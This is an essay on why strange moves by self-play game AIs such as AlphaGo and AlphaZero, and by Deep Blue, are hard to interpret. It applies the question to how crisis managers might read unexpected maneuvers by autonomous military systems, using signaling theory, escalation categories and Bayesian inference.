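# Strange strategies from self-play AI, and whether an opponent could read their purpose in a crisis

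## Self-play, strange moves and the reading of intent

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the 2010s it produced programs that beat the strongest human players at Go and the strongest existing programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It also produced moves that experts at first took for errors. Some were strong and others really were errors, but for a while nobody watching could tell which were which.

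In a board game, the result shows whether a strange move was sound, but a military confrontation may not allow time to wait for the result. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes heavy investment by the United States and China in weapons that select and engage targets with minimal human input. If an adversary's trained system does something that no human commander would do, a crisis manager, meaning an official or commander who must judge the adversary's actions and choose a response while war is still avoidable, has to decide what it means. The crisis manager could read the maneuver as hostile (an attack or preparation for one) or as erratic (a malfunction or a blunder). The maneuver may also have a sensible purpose that the crisis manager never thinks of. How likely that is depends partly on where such maneuvers come from.

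### How self-play produces a move

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the easiest system to follow because one procedure learned all three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it from a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each possible move. The other is the win estimate, a single number for how well the game should turn out from that position. (Strictly, AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the plain chance of winning.)

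AlphaZero simulates a series of continuations from the current position before it moves, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. At each step, a simulation favors moves that have seldom been tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to positions with high win estimates. Moves that continue to look strong are visited most often, and the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

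Training closes the loop. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are close to noise. The program plays both sides of each game, searching before every move, and the rules of the game score the final position. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its win estimates come closer to the results and its policy comes closer to the visit counts from the search. The search looks ahead and the bare policy does not, so the search usually picks better moves, and the policy is always catching up with an improved version of itself. The adjusted network plays the next games. Silver and colleagues compress all of this into one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

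$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the win estimate, so the first term penalizes wrong forecasts. The second term penalizes a policy p that departs from the search's move probabilities π. The third discourages large values of the network's parameters θ, and c sets how strongly.

The expression has no term for human judgment. A move that every grandmaster would reject earns the same credit as a textbook move if the search and the results favor them equally. Training neither penalizes nor rewards strangeness. It also gives no credit for moves that an opponent can understand, since the opponent is the same network or a recent version of it. AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best version so far, and a newer version took over only after winning more than 55 percent of its games against it.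 AlphaZero dropped this contest and always played with its latest parameters.

### Human games or the rules alone

Some self-play systems learn from human games first instead of starting from random play. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of its first champion Go program, engineers showed AlphaGo thousands of expert games to teach it how people play, then had it play against different versions of itself. The policy therefore started from human habits, which influenced where the search looked first. Even with this training, AlphaGo played the most famous strange move, move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol.

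A system that learns without human games can still play like people. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, yet Silver and colleagues found that it independently discovered all twelve of the openings people play most, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and played them frequently during training. The rules of chess allow a limited number of good openings, and human players had already found many of them. Whether a system has seen human games is therefore a poor guide to how odd its play will look. Its play looks odd when its win estimate favors moves that people don't usually make, and sometimes that estimate is wrong.

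Chess and Go are also favorable cases for self-play, because their rules are exact and the program trains on the same game it will later play. For a military system, engineers have to write a simulator and decide what counts as winning in it. Sacks points out that real combat often presents situations that the system did not meet in training or testing. A maneuver that looks strange at sea or in the air may therefore be a discovery about real combat, or it may suit a simulation that differs from real combat in some way nobody noticed.

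### Three layers of purpose

An invented example shows why it can be hard even to say what a maneuver is for. A state wants to show that it can patrol a disputed strait but does not want a fight. Its naval officers put uncrewed boats under a controller trained by self-play and authorize it to shadow a rival's patrol ship at a fixed distance. In the simulator, the side with the better position at the end of a match won, and boats spread around an opponent usually had the better position. So one night the boats form a ring around the patrol ship at exactly the permitted distance.

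The policy selected the ring because rings had led to wins in training. The operators authorized shadowing and never thought about rings. The state wanted to be seen in the strait without a clash. Each of these is a fair answer to what the boats were doing there. "Purpose" applies only loosely to the policy, because training favored certain actions and the policy need not have intended anything by them.

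Analysts of human conflict already separate some of these layers. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study of escalation for the US Air Force, Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND (2008) distinguish the objective of an act from the actor's deeper motivation. For example, Germany introduced gas in the First World War to break the deadlock of the trenches, and only more indirectly to become the dominant power in Europe. The study also describes forces that deliberately took actions their leaders never intended, because orders were unclear or the forces ignored them. Human captains fill the gap between order and act with professional habits that captains in other navies largely share, whereas a trained controller fills it with whatever its simulator happened to reward.

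The controller's owners could partly reconstruct its decision from the win estimates, the visit counts and the continuation that the search expected, but these would not give them the reasons they wanted. Older chess programs such as Stockfish, the champion program that AlphaZero beat, scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen and named, such as king safety and pawn structure, so a programmer could trace a preference to a named feature. AlphaZero's network returns one figure, with no such breakdown. Sacks makes the same complaint about weapons, arguing that engineers who cannot see how a neural network reaches its decisions struggle to predict what it will do in a specific situation. The crew of the patrol ship can see only the positions of the boats, so it has less to go on than the engineers.

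### Signals and indices

States have long read one another's conduct for intent. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave them terms for doing so in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarizes his central distinction between signals and indices. A signal is an action meant to tell another party something, and a deceiver can send signals of intention as easily as an honest party can. An index is behavior that observers take as evidence of what an actor will do because it is too demanding to fake or too much a part of what the actor is.

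An index is useful only to an observer who has a theory connecting the behavior to the intention. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments judge their adversaries, uses social unrest as an example. An official who believes that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest in a rival state as an index of aggression, and one that the rival is unlikely to stage. An official who rejects that theory will learn nothing about the rival's plans from the unrest.

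The ring of boats is not a signal in Jervis's sense, because nobody formed it to tell the patrol ship anything. The decision to send the boats may well have been a signal, and Sacks notes that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can be one too, because it takes the decision to fire out of human hands once the adversary crosses a line. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels coded to engage any foreign craft within a set distance, and he judges it most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the approaching side knows it. A state can announce that distance, but it can hardly announce in advance every formation a learned policy might adopt while respecting it. Sacks also says that a signal succeeds only if the receiver interprets it as the sender meant it. Here the sender meant nothing by the ring, but the receiver may still find a message in it. According to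 Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, a commentary on AI and signaling between states, evolution has disposed people to assume intention where none exists.

The case for calling the ring an index is better. A trained policy's behavior comes from its parameters, which are about as integral to an actor's make-up as anything could be. But that behavior is evidence mainly about the training objective and the simulator, and only for someone who knows how training shapes such systems. It is evidence about the state's aim only as far as that aim shaped the training and the orders.

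A formation of uncrewed boats is also weaker evidence of resolve than the same formation of crewed ships, because it is less costly. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly when it spends resources that the state cannot recover or severely limits the state's later choices. A ring of crewed ships is informative in large part because it puts sailors in danger, and Sacks observes that uncrewed systems lower that risk. A state that understood how its rivals read patterns of behavior could also train a system to display a misleading one, and the behavior would then no longer be hard to fake.

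### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

A misreading matters most when it makes a conflict worse. RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because only one side may consider the threshold significant, the other can escalate without intending to.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. RAND's leading example is the Korean War. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed north after expelling the North Korean army from the South. Washington considered the chance that China would intervene and dismissed it. Beijing had tried to warn that it would, but the warning was too subtle, and Beijing did not realize it had failed. Chinese troops entered the war, which went on for two more years.

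Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody ordered. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

The ring of boats has features of both accidental and inadvertent escalation. It looks accidental because no officer ordered it, and inadvertent because officers deliberately deployed the controller and authorized every position outside the fixed distance. RAND allows for this, treating its categories as ideal types that a single event can combine, but the classification matters because the remedies differ. RAND recommends reliable machinery, clear rules of engagement and good training against accidents, but the controller in the example worked perfectly and kept to its rule. Against inadvertent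 escalation, RAND recommends finding out the other side's thresholds and stating one's own, which works if somebody thinks of the ring beforehand. RAND concedes that sometimes neither side realizes a course of action is escalatory until somebody carries it out, and a maneuver outside human practice is a likely example.

### Reading intent as inference

The crisis manager's problem has a standard form in probability theory, known as Bayes' rule:

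$$P(\text{purpose}\mid\text{maneuver}) \propto P(\text{maneuver}\mid\text{purpose}) \times P(\text{purpose})$$

The left side is how probable each purpose is after the maneuver, which is what the crisis manager wants to know. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor, the likelihood, is how probable this maneuver would be if the adversary had that purpose. The last factor, the prior, is how probable that purpose seemed before the maneuver. An observer calculates the product for every purpose on the list and compares the results.

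The captain's conclusion depends on where the likelihoods come from. Suppose the patrol ship's captain judges the boats by a career spent watching other human captains. Human captains on a shadowing mission practically never close a ring at night, but a few who were preparing to attack have done something a little like it. Both likelihoods are tiny, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so the faint resemblance is enough to make the captain read the maneuver as hostile. If nothing in human practice resembles the maneuver, and it is equally improbable under every purpose, the likelihoods cancel and the prior doesn't change. A captain who already distrusted the adversary still distrusts it, and has learned nothing from an event that probably felt like strong evidence.

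If the captain is considering malfunction as an explanation, it can become the most likely one once the captain decides that no sane purpose would produce the maneuver. A broken machine might do almost anything, so the malfunction hypothesis gives a little probability to every maneuver. This erratic reading is not necessarily the safe one. The Just Security commentary cites research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate over a human error, such as the mistaken shooting down of an aircraft, than over an error by an AI-directed system, apparently because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine.

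The true explanation, shadowing by a controller that had learned to surround, scores poorly throughout because the captain scores shadowing by how people shadow. To turn the products into probabilities, the captain divides each by their sum, which is the probability of the maneuver under the whole list of purposes. A very small sum suggests that the list or the likelihoods are wrong, but the division removes the sum from the answer, which can then look as certain as any other.

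The layers of purpose show where the captain's ignorance lies. If "aim" stands for what the state wants, and if the aim affects the boats only through their orders, then

$$P(\text{maneuver}\mid\text{aim}) = \sum_{\text{orders}} P(\text{maneuver}\mid\text{orders}) \times P(\text{orders}\mid\text{aim})$$

People write the orders, so a rival with long experience can make a fair guess at the second factor. The first factor depends on the trained policy, and its owners can estimate it by running the controller through many simulated encounters and counting how often it makes each move. The captain has no copy to run, so he or she relies on how human captains behave.

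Bayes' rule also describes an ideal observer. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and under President Reagan. Her findings fit best with a theory in which leaders select and interpret evidence according to their own expectations and sometimes fail to revise a belief even after costly, informative behavior. She studied judgments about long-term political intentions, formed over years, and did not ask whether they were correct, so her findings apply to a single night at sea only by analogy. On her account, officials who already think the worst of an adversary tend to attribute its reassuring actions to deception or self-interest. Such officials might also dismiss a state's truthful explanation that its software had chosen the ring, since the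 state would be offering only words.

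## Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. It won the first on March 9 and played black in the second the next day. Toward the end of the first hour of the second game, it played a move on the right side of the board that made the English-language commentators think somebody had made a mistake.

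Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. Areas near the edge are the easiest to enclose because the edge forms part of the boundary, so players count lines inward from the edge and have rules of thumb about each one. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) quote a saying that the fourth line brings influence (the effect of stones on the area around them), the third line brings territory, and the second brings only defeat.

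Lee had just put a white stone on the fourth line. AlphaGo played diagonally next to it, on the fifth line, on the side facing the center, a move called a shoulder hit. Usually the target is a stone on the third line. The attacker presses it toward the edge, the defender collects a strip of territory two lines deep, and the attacker gets a wall facing the middle of the board. Against a stone on the fourth line, the strip is three lines deep, and the three lines nearest the edges hold 192 of the board's 361 points, so AlphaGo's move seemed to give White too much territory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, records its author's first impression of a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side.

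The idea was somewhat familiar to human players. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one contributor pointed out that the professional Takemiya had pressed opponents from as high as the sixth line when building a large center, and would probably have approved of move 37.

### How the search reached the move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol in Seoul had the same basic design, but with improved networks and search and faster hardware.

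Silver and his co-authors first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a site where people play online, to predict the move that a strong player had chosen. Each training step changed the network's parameters σ in the direction

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where s is the position, a is the move the person played, and p is the probability that the network gave to that move. The network therefore learned how likely a strong human was to play each move, which is a different matter from how good the move was.

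The self-play that followed used a second policy network, and its games taught a separate value network to produce the win estimate. In a match, the search took its suggestions from the network trained on human moves. It then judged where they led by combining the value network's estimate with fast simulated games played to the end. At each step it followed the move with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

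Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move. P is the human-trained network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried each move, and c is a constant. With equal visits, a move with a P of 1 in 10,000 gets one-thousandth the bonus of a move with a P of 1 in 10. But a move's bonus grows as the search tries other moves, and once the search has tried a move often, Q matters far more than P. Chris Maddison, a co-author of the paper, confirmed in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that better results can outweigh the search's initial bias toward human moves.

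AlphaGo seems to have found Move 37 at the edge of its search and promoted it after analyzing the variations. The commentator Michael Redmond gave this account to the American Go E-Journal the next day, saying that one of the programmers had looked in AlphaGo's files. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers from the AlphaGo paper that the value network must have supplied the high score, since the fast simulated games also relied on a policy trained on human moves. This inference is sound given the published design, but DeepMind has not confirmed it. Bailey adds that the search might never have sampled the move, and that a second AlphaGo trained the same way might not have learned its value.

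### The 1-in-10,000 figure

The best-known number about move 37 is P, the 1 in 10,000 chance that DeepMind gave the move "of being played by a human" in its post after the match, which History of Information reproduces. Later versions are looser. Google DeepMind's current page on AlphaGo gives a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for the odds that the move would work, or even that AlphaGo would win. AlphaGo's win estimate was a separate number, and it must have compared well with the estimates for other moves, or the search would have settled on one of those.

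The figure is also a network's estimate of what people would play, and nobody counted how often strong players choose such a move in such a position. Fan Hui claimed in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced human player would ever have played move 37, but the figure doesn't support so strong a claim. AlphaGo's network gave the same odds to a move Lee himself played in the fourth game.

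### How the observers changed their minds

Redmond, an American professional of 9 dan (the highest rank), was explaining the game on DeepMind's live stream with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. He put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he thought its position was a transmission error. This was reasonable, since a person, the DeepMind researcher Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones on the real board. Redmond said that a more normal move would have gone lower down, in support of Black's stones in the corner. The commentators checked their screens and found that the stone was where Redmond had first put it, but this did not show whether the move was good. Redmond called the move very surprising, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake.

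Lee took about 15 minutes to answer. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes, while a reporter in Seoul put it at nearly 15. He was away from the board for part of that time, and one commentator guessed that he had gone to wash his face. He replied with a stone directly beside AlphaGo's, protecting the upper part of the board instead of solidifying the right side.

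Fan Hui, who had advised the AlphaGo team since losing to the program himself, also found the move odd at first. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful and "not a human move". His months of playing against AlphaGo gave him evidence that Redmond lacked. But he told the story after AlphaGo had won, and people who know how something turned out tend to remember having seen it coming.

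According to second-hand reports in emeraldemon's thread, Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at the move and judged it middling by professional standards. Soon after the game, another contributor replied that these professionals might have to reconsider, because Lee had resigned after 211 moves and the commentators had by then found no serious errors in his play.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, but the American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The value of move 37 became easier to see as the area around it filled up. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the same day that two earlier black moves, 15 and 29, made sense after move 37, and that professionals would normally have played move 15 much later. Black ended up with about ten points of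 territory in that area.

Redmond had first suspected a misplaced stone, but by Friday, the day after the game, he was praising "an exquisite game by AlphaGo". By then he knew the result, had had a night to think, and had the programmer's report from the files, though he admitted he still didn't understand the mechanics. Lee told the press conference after the game that he had never felt he was leading. He later said he had regarded AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move, which convinced him it was creative.

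### Did the move decide the game?

DeepMind has always credited the move with a large part in the victory. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) writes that it "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because both players chose their later moves with the stone in view and AlphaGo searched afresh on every turn. The stone could have become useful even if AlphaGo had not planned that use when it played the move.

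People who followed the game closely at the time mostly blamed Lee's loss on something other than move 37. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. In Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime, when each player has one-minute periods in which to move. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in middle-game play in the center. Move 37 faced the center, so it may have been one of several causes. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after the move. It also notes that all these verdicts are hard to confirm, because AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage late in the game, and in March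 2016 there was no stronger player to consult.

Go programs have since passed that level. KataGo, a freely available program, is so strong that the Korean champion Shin Jinseo took a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move at the start, when he beat it two games to one in 2026, according to Lantz's *Go Lives*. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) applied KataGo to the game and found that it would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. According to KataGo's main developer in *What was so great about Move 37*, an online discussion, the evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves around it. Both players had other moves about equally good, and Lee's response was fine. Surprises from later programs have had a much bigger effect on how professionals play.

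Move 37 was good, and the experts who laughed at it were wrong. But it was not the only good move available and did not swing the game, so later accounts have exaggerated its importance. KataGo's evaluation assumes strong play afterward and does not account for how a surprise affects a person. Lee spent about a sixth of his remaining time on one reply, and he later had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods, where Yoo saw the mistakes. If move 37 contributed much to the defeat, it more likely did so by using up Lee's time than through the stone's position. Nobody has shown that it did, and AlphaGo also used up its own two hours. A strange move that was bad might have taken Lee just as long to answer.

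### Why good players misread it

The observers knew the exact rules, knew that AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and had seen it beat Lee the day before. But they didn't know what strong play looks like when it doesn't come from a person. Suppose, with invented error rates, that somebody misplaces one stone in 1,000 and that a misplaced stone lands on this particular point one time in ten. The probability that a stone arrives there by accident is then 1 in 10,000. A commentator who judges by human habits gives a deliberate move there the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the two explanations are about equally likely, and Redmond's suspicion that the stone was misplaced was sensible.

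KataGo's developer reports that a recent version of its policy network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. This is compatible with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, because AlphaGo's network had learned to predict human moves and KataGo's learned from self-play. Assuming the same rate of accidents, a commentator who started from KataGo's figure would favor a deliberate move over an accident by 2,500 to 1. Fan Hui's months of practice games had presumably moved his expectations partway toward KataGo's figure.

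People who agreed that the move was good still disagreed about its purpose. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared later attacks. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can give a real explanation in words. The sequences that follow are fairly obvious, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will prove favorable over the next 50 to 100 moves. On this view, explanations like Go Magic's describe what the stone ended up doing, while AlphaGo chose it because of a learned preference for some positions over others. A modern professional might come to share that preference through practice without being able to put it into words.

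Lee found a sound answer to move 37. Under the rules, AlphaGo could not move again until he replied, so he could look for a move that held up against whatever it might do next, whether or not he understood the purpose of move 37.

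## Strange moves that were real errors: AlphaGo in 2016 and Deep Blue in 1997

Move 37 turned out to be sound, and by the end of that week in Seoul commentators had learned to give AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt. But AlphaGo made real errors in the match. It also gave up points for good reasons, and nobody could reliably tell the errors from the good moves by looking at the board.

### Slack moves and the win-probability objective

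Go players call a move slack when it gains less than another move would have. Late in the second game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, commentators thought it looked like an obvious mistake. But AlphaGo chose moves to raise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

Suppose AlphaGo must choose between a move that wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and one that wins by twenty points 90 percent of the time. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two moves are worth

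$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90 \times 1 - 0.10 \times 1 = 0.80$$

AlphaGo plays the first move, because the second doubles its risk of losing, from 5 percent to 10. A player who wanted the largest average margin would choose the second. If either move loses by ten points when it fails, the first has an average margin of about zero and the second an average margin of 17 points, so AlphaGo's choice would look to that player like a 17-point mistake.

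AlphaGo's slack moves were not necessarily cautious. If a third move also won 95 percent of the time, but by twenty points, AlphaGo's objective would not favor it over the half-point win. Some slack moves may therefore have been safer, while others may have been chosen from moves that were nearly tied in win probability and differed only in points. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional, suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". His reading fits both possibilities, since it implies only that AlphaGo's win estimate was high.

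An's reading helps only someone who already has some idea who is ahead, and in the second game the professional commentators could not tell. Under AlphaGo's objective, a loss by half a point is no better than a loss by forty, so when it is behind it has no reason to keep the score close, and its best chance can be a gamble that usually makes matters worse. An observer who sees AlphaGo give up points therefore can't tell from this alone whether its win estimate is very high or very low. A high estimate may also be wrong, as it was in the fourth game.

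### Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's reply

Lee had already lost the match when he played white in the fourth game on March 13. He took territory around the edges, let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the center, and then invaded. Commentators had begun to think his position was lost when he played move 78, a wedge in the center of the board. Gu Li, one of the professionals who had reportedly laughed at move 37, called move 78 a "divine move" and said he had not expected it. AlphaGo's network had given it the same low probability as move 37.

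AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. Its win estimate was then about 70 percent and did not collapse until move 87, four turns later. Demis Hassabis first tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well. According to WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then clarified that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network. AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves from move 87 to move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180, once its estimate had fallen below 20 percent.

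Spectators couldn't see AlphaGo's win estimate and were unsure what they were watching. The Verge reported that commentators wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or strategies that would work in the end, as strange moves often had that week. They had good reason to hesitate. After the third game, An and his colleague David Ormerod had written that AlphaGo was stronger than any human player they knew of, and a weaker player who can't follow a stronger one's move should usually assume he has missed something. The Verge settled the question by citing tweets from Hassabis, who could see the win estimate.

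But even the win estimate gave the engineers no warning between moves 79 and 87, because the network that produced it had misjudged the position. When the estimate then collapsed, they still could not tell from it what had gone wrong. Hassabis said after the game that DeepMind was not sure what had happened (Inverse, *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*). The team was still going over the key points with Michael Redmond at breakfast the next day, according to Garlock (2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

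By then Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and become convinced that move 78 didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports him, with KataGo still giving Black a comfortable lead after the move. So the most admired human move of the match had a refutation that AlphaGo missed, and the professionals who praised the move during the game apparently missed it too.

Ormerod suggested that the search had discarded the critical line because it looked irrelevant. That could explain why AlphaGo did not expect move 78, but the program then searched from the new position and still chose the wrong reply. According to Wikipedia's summary, DeepMind's Aja Huang said at a Dutch university in June 2016 that the policy network had not guided the search precisely enough to the correct continuation after move 78. This fits the published design, since the search would have given few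 simulations at the start to a good reply that people rarely play. Huang said the team had since patched the weakness and that the program would now keep Black's advantage.

Ormerod considered AlphaGo's very bad moves from 87 to 101 typical of programs that search by sampling many possible continuations. Once such a program is behind, it has nothing to lose by playing long shots, so its objective explains some of the reckless play. The moves were still bad, since AlphaGo might have done better by playing solidly and waiting for Lee to make a mistake.

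### A move in game 5 that nobody could classify

The last game, on March 15, included another doubtful case. After AlphaGo won, Google wrote that an early move "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". On the same page, Redmond compared AlphaGo's move 48 to the mistake in the fourth game. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early on. These remarks are very probably about the same passage of play, in the bottom right of the board, on which Google, the program's owner, had published two opinions.

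The case for a mistake is stronger, because moves 48 to 58 used up threats and latent possibilities that AlphaGo could have kept for later, and they let Lee take the lead. Redmond speculated that AlphaGo had overlooked a tactic called the tombstone squeeze. Human players learn it as a pattern, but a program that doesn't recognize it has to calculate a long sequence of moves to find it. An amateur who knew the pattern might therefore have spotted the error before AlphaGo did.

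AlphaGo was level again by move 90 and won after 280 moves. Its victory did not show that move 48 was good, because a strong enough player can make a mistake and still win. A game's result is much stronger evidence about who played better overall than about the quality of any single move. Google probably would not have suggested that the move was creative if AlphaGo had lost.

### Deep Blue's last move in game 1

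Observers had been just as unsure about a computer's moves in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue was not trained by self-play. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, credit its success to special chess chips, massively parallel hardware, a search that followed some lines further than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full time on its chess knowledge, according to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, and another IBM researcher used neural networks to help tune the evaluation. Deep Blue is a useful comparison because people misread its moves even though so much human chess knowledge had gone into it.

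Kasparov was winning the first game when Deep Blue made its 44th move. It could have given check with a rook and held out longer. Instead it moved the rook to the far end of the board, where it did nothing to stop Kasparov's pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one square of promotion, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

Deep Blue's move came from a bug. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, told this to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He repeated it on the radio to Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, saying that the program was calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, another builder, had already described the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. A contributor to the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, in which Hyatt took part,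 quotes the passages. The bug was in how the program handled time, and it had earlier made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn for no reason in a training game. Joseph Hoane finally fixed it on the night after the first game.

Silver argues in his book, as quoted by Boyd (2015), that Kasparov took the blunder for a sign of "superior intelligence". The reasoning would be that a strong program in a lost position should choose whatever delays defeat the longest. If it rejects the obvious delaying move, perhaps it has calculated far enough ahead to see that this move loses too. A worse-looking move would then suggest deeper calculation. Campbell told Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", and that Kasparov had not considered a bug as an explanation.

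How much of this happened is in dispute. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. He called his account of its effect on Kasparov a theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov said through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. Frederic Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team during the match, was in a good position to confirm the story, but in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014) he reprinted a grandmaster's old analysis and left readers to judge for themselves.

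Accounts from 1997 give the story little support. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov after the first game and say that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. They don't discuss the 44th move. *Chess* (1997), a column in The Independent written after the second game, printed the move without comment and asked what the machine had been "playing at" in the first game, a phrase that doesn't suggest deep calculation.

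The best evidence that an expert could make such a mistake comes from the forum thread. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, first called the bug story nonsense. Another contributor said that Hyatt had analyzed the 44th move and suggested it might have been the best one Deep Blue saw, which would imply an extraordinarily deep search. The contributor added that this made it more believable that Kasparov's team had reasoned the same way. Hyatt accepted the bug after seeing Hsu's account, but he still considered its supposed effect on Kasparov idle speculation.

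Two of Deep Blue's builders describe the bug, so it is well established. It is plausible that Kasparov's side misread the move, but the evidence is second-hand, and nobody has shown that a misreading affected the match.

### Game 2 and the suspicion of human help

The second game affected Kasparov much more clearly. Playing Black, he aimed for a closed position, where computers were thought to be weak, and expected the machine to take material when he offered it. Around move 36, Deep Blue could have sent its queen after Black's pawns. John Nunn, the grandmaster whose notes Friedel reprinted, calculated that this would have won two pawns but given Kasparov considerable counterplay. He wrote that most programs of the time would have taken the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, and on its next move it put its bishop on the square in front of Black's central pawn, which ended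 Kasparov's only hope of active play.

Kasparov could not believe that a machine had chosen the bishop move. According to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*, when an audience member asked him after the third game whether he suspected human intervention, he compared it to the goal that Diego Maradona scored against England in 1986 and attributed to the hand of God. Kasparov argued that only the best players in the world could find the bishop move, yet the same player had then overlooked an easy draw at the end of the same game. He concluded that something other than the computer might have supplied the move.

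Both moves have an ordinary explanation. Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for the bishop move. The program first ranked the queen raid highest, and the raid's score rose from 53 to 55 on the machine's internal scale. When the search went one step deeper, that score fell to 32, below the bishop move's 37, so Deep Blue played the bishop move. Hyatt ran the same position on Crafty, which made the same switch within seconds. He argued that Kasparov had been wrong to think that the queen raid won a pawn. The log seems to show about 200 seconds of thought, whereas Schaeffer and Plaat put the time at about 15 minutes. They also attribute the choice to a search that found a flaw in the original plan.

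The draw lay slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search. A program of this kind searches almost everything up to a certain depth and very little past it, so it can play a superb move and a bad one in the same game. Kasparov assumed that a human player who found the bishop move would probably have been strong enough to avoid the later mistake too.

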